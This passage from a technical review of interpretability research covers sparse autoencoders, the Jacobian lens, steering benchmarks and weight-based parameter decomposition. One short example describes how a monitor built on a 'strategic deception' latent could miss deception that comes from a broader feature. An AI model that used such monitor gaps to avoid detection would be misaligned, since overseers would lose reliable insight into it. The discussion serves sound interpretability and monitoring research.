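where the model runs once with the original activation vector h and once with the reconstruction ĥ in its place. The language model's own weights stay fixed. A third version adds the reconstruction error at all later layers, so that the model's intermediate steps also stay close to the original. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small that damage the model's predictions by similar amounts.

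| Training target | Active latents (L0) | Live latents | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE thus needs about twice as many active latents for the same predictions. It also seems to split features more. For example, it had separate latents for "led by", "goes by" and "stop by", while latents in the third SAE responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. Some of the fine detail in ordinary dictionaries may therefore improve reconstruction but have little effect on the model's behaviour.

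However, Braun and colleagues also found that SAEs trained only on the output learned quite different latents from different seeds and considerably changed the activations in later layers. Many dictionaries can apparently produce the same output through different intermediate activations. Only the ordinary SAEs and the third version, which were trained to match internal activations, learned similar latents across seeds. Preserving behaviour is therefore too weak a requirement to single out one dictionary.

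### Directions defined by their effect on words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic looked in Claude models for a small store of information shared by many processes, like the one that global workspace theory in neuroscience proposes for the brain. They used directions in the model's activations, each defined by what it makes the model more likely to say.

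Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, relies on derivatives. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how much each entry of one vector changes when we slightly change each entry of another. The J-lens vectors for layer ℓ are built in three steps:

1. For a token at position t, compute how a small change to its activation vector at layer ℓ would change the final-layer vector at position t and at every later position.
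2. Average these Jacobians over positions and over 1,000 prompts. The result is a single matrix, J_ℓ.
3. Multiply J_ℓ by the unembedding matrix, which produces the token scores. Each row of the product is a J-lens vector, and there is one for every token in the vocabulary.

The J-lens vector for "spider" is the direction that most raises the score of the token "spider", now or later in the text, on average over many contexts. Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt would also reflect how that prompt uses the concept.

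The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation vector has dimensions, so there are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a weighted sum of J-lens vectors. To make the problem manageable, the decomposition uses only a few vectors, usually at most 25, with strengths that cannot be negative. A standard sparse-coding algorithm picks the combination, which is the sparse part of the activation vector. Subtracting it from the activation vector gives the remainder.

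### Swapping the sparse part and the remainder

In the basic swap test, the model is told, for example, to think of a sport and then name it. If it has chosen soccer, the test exchanges the strengths of the "soccer" and "rugby" J-lens vectors in the activation and leaves everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then answers "rugby". Across 14 categories, the replacements all started outside the ten most likely answers, and the swap moved them into the top five in 88 per cent of trials.

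That result is unsurprising because the J-lens picks out directions that make the model say particular words. A stricter test starts with a representation of each concept that doesn't depend on the lens. For example, the researchers recorded the activation vector just before the model answered "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split this concept vector into a sparse part, made of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder.

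The sparse part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance. Exchanging it still put the second concept in the top five on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the remainder was exchanged. Holding the concept's J-lens strengths at their original values reduced the remainder's effect to zero, so that effect had come from later layers using the remainder to rebuild the sparse part.

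The test rescaled all these changes to the same size. Before rescaling, a part with 6.5 per cent of the squared length is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, because √0.065 is about 0.25. The test therefore shows that the sparse part has much more effect per unit of length, but not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

Questions that require an unspoken step are a better test of whether the model computes with these directions. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify a spider before it can answer "8". Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changed the answer to "6". Across 90 such questions, swapping the sparse part of the intermediate concept changed the top answer to match on 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent, but only 6 per cent when the sparse part was prevented from changing.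 Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which is evidence against the "spider" vector simply containing some of the answer "8".

The remainder matters for other tasks. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language, but it continued the passage in Spanish. Changing the J-lens strengths for a line's length from the forties to the sixties changed the length the model reported, but not where it broke the line. An earlier Claude model used a six-dimensional curve of character counts to choose its line breaks. A model can apparently hold the same information in two forms and use them for different purposes, so a swap that has no effect on one task is only weak evidence that the direction is unused.

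### How the J-lens set compares with an SAE dictionary

The J-lens and an SAE both provide more directions than the activation space has dimensions, and both describe an activation vector using a few of those directions with positive strengths. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at a time in the middle layers, which is well within the usual range for an SAE. The main difference is that SAE training chooses directions that rebuild the activations, while the J-lens calculates its directions from the model's later layers and isn't designed to reconstruct anything. J-lens vectors explain at most 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explain. Each J-lens vector also comes with a label, whereas researchers have to work out the meaning of an SAE latent after training.

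*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that, if activations are sparse sums of features, J-lens vectors may be a small subset of those features. Most SAE latents lie largely outside this subset and tend to track syntax and other low-level properties. In some layers, the latents most closely aligned with the J-lens set had an even stronger effect on the next MLP layer than the J-lens vectors did. Those latents may be closer to the directions the model uses, because an SAE can also represent concepts that don't fit in one token, such as "prompt injection", which the J-lens can show only as two separate words.

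There are other reasons to doubt that each J-lens vector is a basic unit. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) separates immediate effects on the next tokens from longer-range effects of a few positions, and proposes averaging over only some pairs of positions, which gives different vectors. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that every J-lens vector is a weighted sum of the singular vectors of J_ℓ, the perpendicular directions along which the averaged later layers respond independently. But any matrix can be decomposed this way, so this alone doesn't show that the singular vectors are more basic than the J-lens vectors.

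### Tracing a computation through latents

Interventions on SAE latents also suggest that many of them affect the output. Braun and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Cunningham and colleagues that a model's output was more sensitive to changes along latent directions than along principal components. Steering with Gemma's context-binding latents usually moved the text towards the intended topic.

In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues extended this to whole computations with sparse feature circuits, which are graphs of the latents that contribute to a particular output. Removing thousands of latents one at a time would be slow, so they estimated the effects from derivatives. If m measures the output, such as the difference between the scores of two possible answers, then

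effect of removing latent i ≈ −zᵢ × (∂m/∂zᵢ).

For a latent with activation 3 and a derivative of 0.2, the estimated change in m from removing the latent is −0.6. One backward pass through the model gives the derivatives for all latents. The estimate is exact only if m changes linearly with the latent's activation, so large effects need to be checked by removing the latent and measuring m.

The method connects latents to a specific computation, and Marks and colleagues used the results to improve classifiers. But the method doesn't show that the latents are the right units. If an SAE split one feature into three latents, all three would appear in the graph with real effects. Much of the measured effect also passed through the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the latents don't capture.

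### Contests with simpler methods

If SAE latents correspond to a model's features, they should be good at detecting concepts and steering the model towards them. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAE latents with simpler methods on two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 500 concepts per layer taken from published descriptions of the SAEs' own latents. Difference of means was the most successful simple method for detection. It used 144 examples per concept, and subtracted the average activation vector over texts without the concept from the average over texts with it.

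In the table, the detection score is the chance that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The steering score runs from 0 to 2. It combines how well the response includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English, and it is close to zero if the response does very badly on any of the three.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
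| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First component of texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Choosing the latent from the same dictionary with labelled examples closes about 90 per cent of the gap in detection between the SAE and difference of means, so most of the failure at detection comes from inaccurate descriptions. Wu and colleagues note that automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Choosing better latents did not improve steering, however. The high score for word counts suggests that the test texts contain obvious vocabulary, so good detection here is weak evidence of what the model represents.

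Linear probes are among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering. A probe's direction can differ from the feature's own, as in Garg and colleagues' "cat" and "happy" example, so steering with it can also change other features. How well a direction detects a concept is therefore a poor guide to whether the model uses that direction for it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, obtained much better steering with SAEs for Gemma-2-9B. They matched latents to the tags users gave posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several forums, the latents did about as well as *AxBench*'s result for LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adding small trainable matrices to its weights. The latents still did worse than prompting.

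The new test was also easier in some ways. Prompting improved with the new labels too, probably because the concepts were simpler, and the test included only concepts for which the SAE had a well-matched latent. The results show that some latents steer well, but not that the dictionary has a good latent for every concept. The latents steered nearly as well when Jørgensen and Hansen chose them by when they were active, without checking their effect on the output. The text that activates these latents tends to be about the same concept as the text they produce.

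### Probing and the decision at Google DeepMind

Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2025, for detection alone. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE latents of Gemma-2-9B did not outperform classifiers that used the original activation vectors, even when examples were few, labels were wrong or classes were very uneven.

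An SAE computes its latents from the activation vector, so they can't contain information that the vector lacks. With plenty of data, we could expect the latents to match the vector's performance at best. The tests with few examples are stronger evidence against the SAE, because a latent that isolated the right concept should have made the task much easier to learn.

In response to the negative results, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority in 2025, though it still released the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries later that year. Peng, Movva and colleagues point to newer studies in which SAEs do better on known concepts, especially when cost matters. They mainly argue that SAEs are best at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for, which these comparisons don't test. One application searches for concepts that predict how many people click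 on a headline. Such a discovery can be valuable even if the language model has no single feature for the concept, so it isn't evidence for a feature basis either.

Even a perfect dictionary could lose these comparisons. If the concept a researcher wants to steer is an equal mixture of four perpendicular features, each feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the mixture, so no single latent can match a direction fitted to the whole concept. But the same explanation could be offered for a dictionary with the wrong features, so it needs evidence that a small combination of the dictionary's latents does succeed. In Makelov and colleagues' sparse-control test, which allows such combinations, dictionaries built from labels still did better than trained SAEs.

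### What a difference of means contains

Difference of means finds a direction for whatever distinguishes two sets of texts, and that may be several things. Suppose feature A is active with strength 1 in every text with the target concept and in none of the others. Feature B, in a perpendicular direction, is active with the same strength in 60 per cent of the first set and 20 per cent of the second. The result is

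(a + 0.6b) − 0.2b = a + 0.4b,

where a and b are the two feature directions. Its cosine similarity with a is 0.93, so it should steer well even though it is a mixture. With ten such extra features, the similarity falls to 0.62. More examples don't help, because the correlation is part of the data.

In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tried to predict when these directions work, using the squared distance between the two averages divided by the total variance within the two sets. Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the model's choice between two answers. In artificial data with a planted direction, it had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the planted one. A well-separated concept is thus more likely to have a clean direction,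 though they stress that their evidence is only correlational.

The difference-of-means method can also miss a feature entirely. If a feature is equally often +1 and −1 in texts with the concept and always 0 in the others, its average is zero in both sets. To capture such differences, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) multiplied activations by a large random matrix and applied a nonlinear function (*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*). They calculated the difference of means in the larger space, added it there and converted the result back to an ordinary activation vector. This improved steering in tests of truthfulness, among others. Because the axes of the larger space are random, their usefulness for steering doesn't show that they are the model's features.

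## Whether activations alone can reveal the model's own units

Interventions test directions that researchers have already chosen, and most methods for choosing them use only activations. But a pattern in the activations may come from the text rather than from the model. So a dictionary could be sparse, interpretable and reproducible even if its features aren't the units the model computes with. Some researchers have begun to look for those units in the weights instead.

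### Patterns that come from the text

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) credits Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) with the concern that methods based on activations may miss structure in the weights that affects the output.

Activations depend on both the model's weights and the text it processes. Suppose a model takes in two numbers, x and y, and treats them as unrelated. If every example in the data lies on a curve in the x–y plane, the activations will lie on a curve too. An SAE will divide this curve into segments and assign a latent to each, even though the model never uses the relation between x and y. A transcoder has the same problem, because it learns from the same examples.

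A model can also use a direction that doesn't stand out in its activations. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer uses only a weighted sum of their values. As x varies, the ten values trace a curve in ten dimensions. PCA and SAEs return directions that follow this curve, and probably none of them is the direction given by the weights in that sum. But the gradient of the output with respect to the ten values points along that direction for every x, so information about how the model uses its activations is enough to find it in this simple case. Finding the direction would be much harder if thousands of such computations shared the same neurons.

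A forum post, *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features…*, gives two examples of how an SAE's latents could differ from the features a language model uses. In the first, the model's training text excludes Wikipedia, but the SAE's training text includes it. The SAE may learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, although the model was never trained on that format. In the second, a model plays the strategy games Civilization and Risk, and an SAE learns a latent for strategic deception because cases of deception in these games form a cluster. If the model relies on a broader feature for power dynamics, a monitor that tracks only the deception latent will miss other deception that comes from the broader feature.

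The post proposes testing whether someone without the dataset can tell five SAE latents from five made-up directions with similar properties. This would be possible in toy models of superposition, since anyone can read their feature directions from the weights. It is harder in language models. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 report by Chris Olah and others on the connection between two features, which researchers calculate from the weights and the two features' directions. Other features that overlap with those directions add interference to the result. For one feature in a one-layer language model, the interference was about as large as the intended connections, so no cut-off could separate them. Olah's group labelled the report low-confidence.

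The best reply to the data objection is that training rewards a language model for using almost any regularity that helps it predict text, so the model likely represents common patterns in its training data. But a model has limited capacity and can't use every regularity, and SAEs also find interpretable latents in transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. A sparse, interpretable latent therefore needs further evidence before we can call it a feature of the model, although the objection doesn't show that most latents are artefacts.

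### Fifty attributes and five hundred animals

A thought experiment from an online discussion among researchers illustrates how much a sparse dictionary can differ from the model's own variables. In it, a model draws animals on request. Its early layers identify the requested animal and summarise it as 50 numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The later layers draw the animal from these numbers and have no separate variable for "giraffe".

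Suppose that users ask for 500 kinds of animal, and that the attributes are independent and follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each attribute has its own perpendicular axis, so the model stores 50 variables in 50 dimensions and doesn't need superposition. Two dictionaries can reconstruct its activations perfectly:

| | One pair of latents per attribute | One latent per animal |
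|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 100 | 500 |
| Active latents per drawing | 50 | 1 |
| Average total activation | about 40 | about 7 |

The attribute dictionary needs a pair of latents for each attribute because attributes can be negative. The average absolute value of an attribute is 0.8, so the activations sum to 40. The animal dictionary needs only one activation, equal to the vector's length, about √50. Both L0 and L1 penalties therefore favour the animal dictionary. A TopK SAE with one active latent would always select the right animal, because a vector's readout is largest along its own direction.

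The result looks just like superposition. There are ten times as many interpretable directions as dimensions, and the average overlap between two of them is only about 0.11. The latents would also pass a steering test. Moving the activations towards the giraffe direction makes the drawing more like a giraffe, because every direction in this space affects the drawing. But someone who set the 50 numbers by hand could make the model draw a unicorn, even if no user had asked for one and no latent stood for it. A larger dictionary would add latents such as "fat giraffe" instead of latents for the attributes.

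In this example, the activations can't reveal the attribute axes, because rotated axes describe a Gaussian cloud equally well. The later weights might reveal them. If one neuron responds only to furriness and another only to tail length, each attribute connects to few neurons, while nearly every animal latent would connect to every neuron.

One participant in the discussion replied that language models are different because they do many unrelated tasks. The height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and the state of a computer program rarely matter at the same time. Suppose a model has 1,000 such tasks, each with 50 attributes, and does one task at a time. Its 50,000 attributes can't all have perpendicular axes in a few thousand dimensions, so it needs superposition. A dictionary of attributes would need 100,000 latents, while a dictionary with one latent for each of 500 cases per task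 would need 500,000. An SAE with only 100,000 latents might learn the attributes if it allowed 50 latents to be active at once.

The animal example shows that a long list of sparse, interpretable directions is weak evidence of superposition, but it doesn't show that SAEs find the wrong units in language models. In the version with many tasks, the activations are sparse between tasks and dense within them, so a group of dimensions for each task may be a better unit than a single direction.

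### The strong feature hypothesis

Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, made a broader case in a 2024 essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The hypothesis is that nearly all of a model's features are directions and that each direction has a single meaning people can understand on its own. If both claims are true, a large enough list of features would describe everything the model does. Smith accepted that many features are directions but doubted that the list could be complete.

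One difficulty is that there is no obvious list of simple concepts to find. "Dog" may be one concept or a combination of breeds, and "greyhound" may be simpler or more complex than "dog". Such a list can always become more detailed without explaining more. Smith compares this to a Borges character who gives every number its own name and so loses the system that makes numbers useful.

Some variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the input or output. A latent's role can depend on the task. When Smith studied how small Pythia models handle relative clauses, several latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that most strongly activated them suggested more specific meanings.

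Smith's most fundamental argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones. A chess player may have a mental picture of the board, but choosing a move from the picture is as hard as choosing it from the board. At some point, the player must be disposed to move in certain ways without consulting another representation. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because of a search 200 moves deep, and it may have no feature that represents the reason.

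This is a good argument against explaining a model through features alone, but a weaker one against a true feature basis, which only has to list what the activation vectors contain, not every rule the model follows. A knight's position could be a feature in the activations, for example, while the rule for how knights move is implicit in the weights. A reply to the essay also gives a reason to expect linear features in some places. If a later layer makes a yes-or-no decision with a flat boundary, only the direction perpendicular to that boundary affects the decision.

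In the same discussion, Smith noted that the strong version seems to predict that well-tuned SAEs will converge on one list, and knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. The evidence has since improved. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SAEs recovered every planted feature when L0 was correct, and many latents for text embeddings persist as dictionaries grow. Neither result shows that SAEs converge on a complete list for a language model.

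Another reply is that a decomposition can be useful without being unique. If a model represents colour and shape separately, a latent for "red square" is still evidence that the model has information about both. The forum post on model features treats this as a reasonable view of SAEs, but it means giving up the claim that latents are the model's own units. That becomes a problem when we want to generalise, as with the deception monitor that works only in two games. Showing that a model has no worrying features would also require a complete catalogue, whereas an incomplete one can be enough to find an example.

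### Splitting weights into components

The weights specify everything the model does, but Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix can usually be split into a sum of components in many different ways. Suppose each component is a matrix uvᵀ, which reads its input along v and writes the result along u. The 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, is the sum of one component that copies the horizontal part and one that copies the vertical part. It is also the sum of two such components along axes rotated by 45 degrees, or by any other angle. A round Gaussian cloud has the same ambiguity.

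Parameter decomposition narrows the choice by asking which components the model needs on which inputs. The components must add up to the original weights, each must be simple, and as few as possible should be necessary for any one input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train an adversarial version of the method as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of components uvᵀ plus a remainder, so that the total always equals the original matrix. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
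2. For every token, use a second network to estimate the importance g of each component, from 0 (the model doesn't need it) to 1 (the model needs all of it).
3. Multiply each component by m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1. Important components stay at full strength, while unimportant ones can take any strength.
4. Run the model with these altered weights and compare its output with the original. Some runs choose r at random, and others search for the values that change the output most.
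5. Adjust the components and importance estimates to keep the output the same while making fewer components important. Further penalties keep the remainder small and discourage components that are important on many tokens.

The third step is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose training replaced one component with three full-strength copies and marked each as important in a third of contexts. In any context, two copies would be "unimportant", but the altered weights could still include them at full strength. Their combined output would then be three times the original, and the loss would rise. An SAE has no such constraint, because its narrow latents can stay off in the wrong contexts.

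### A stable count but unstable components

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. Of the 38,912 available components, 9,972 remained in use, and about 205 were important for an average token.

They then repeated the training with half, twice and four times as many available components. The number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000 each time, with similar sparsity and accuracy. (The main run also falls in this range under the different definition of "in use" applied in this comparison.) But when they increased transcoder dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number in use grew almost in proportion.

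The method also found dense components, although it favours sparse ones. Two components in the second layer's attention, which together direct attention to recent tokens, are important on 96.7 and 99.8 per cent of tokens. Removing their interaction eliminated this pattern in every head that had clearly shown it. A component can therefore have a clear function and still be active almost all the time.

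The components themselves vary between seeds, so a stable number of them is not strong evidence for true units. The table shows how similar each component or latent was, on average, to its best match in a run with another seed.

| What the comparison covers | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Directions that components read (v) | 0.52 |
| Directions that components write (u) | 0.48 |
| Whole components (uvᵀ) | 0.28 |
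| Transcoders trained to match each MLP layer's output | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained to match the model's final output | 0.44 |

Untrained components scored 0.13 for single directions and 0.01 for whole components, so the method finds something reproducible. Its training target explains part of the gap, since transcoders trained on the final output do no better. Grouping components that are important on the same tokens raised the similarity of whole components only to 0.32. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be no single true set of components, because neural networks allow many equally good solutions.

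Only 2.7 per cent of components in the smallest decomposition had several matches in the largest, compared with 57 per cent for transcoders. This could mean that components don't split, but given the low agreement, it could also mean that few of them match anything closely.

The more serious failure is that the components don't meet the requirement that defines them. Removing unimportant components in any combination should leave the output almost unchanged. But a 20-step search for the most harmful combination produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output. The divergence was 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320, by which point the output had changed drastically.

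Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness may be too strict a requirement. Suppose 10,000 unimportant components each shift the score of a token by 0.001, half up and half down. Removing a random selection would usually shift the score by less than 0.1, but removing every component that pushes the score up would shift it by 5. Each component is unimportant on its own, and only a very unusual selection does damage. But we would also expect such damage if the importance estimates were wrong, and nobody has worked out how much robustness a correct decomposition should have.

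The important components don't fully reproduce the model either. Keeping only those components raised the prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after about a tenth of its training. Shi and colleagues add that no one has tested whether the method separates real connections from interference in cases where the right answer is known. The method also assumes that a model's mechanisms add up in its weights, which may not be true.

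Parameter decomposition therefore defines a model's units better than an SAE does, because its components have to account for what the model computes, but it has not yet produced a better list of those units. Its importance estimates also depend on text, so two mechanisms that the model always uses together in the training data would still be hard to separate.

### Narrower targets and larger models

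Vigouroux and Sharkey obtained more consistent components by decomposing only the part of a model that handles chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large remainder component. In the same four-layer model, they targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Two seeds gave very similar components, especially in the directions they read. The decomposition for both lines together had 77 components, 69 of which closely matched components from decompositions of each line alone.

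They then used the method on a 12-layer model. Removing the components specific to these lines erased the completions and left the model's behaviour on other text almost unchanged. They also swapped the output directions of two pairs of components, after which the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". Training had not optimised for this swap, so its success is good evidence that the components produce the completions, though they tried it only on these two pairs. Short memorised phrases are also an easy case. If a model has redundant mechanisms for a task, the method may find only some and leave the others in the remainder.

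The evidence from larger models is less favourable to the original method. Cao and colleagues decomposed one weight matrix in each of three models and tested whether the components were interpretable. They gave a language model four texts in which a component was active and one from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20. Components from the adversarial method scored 0.37 in GPT-2 small, 0.20 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 in Qwen-3-8B.

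Cao and colleagues' own method, which trains an SAE and a weight decomposition together so that each latent also switches one weight component on or off, scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. Removing selected components from the weights changed the intended features more selectively than removing random ones, by a factor of 6.7 for single features in Qwen. These components are easier to understand and edit, but the method uses a sparse dictionary of activations to choose them, so the objection that latents may describe the text rather than the model applies again. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination, which was the main reason to expect that components would not split.
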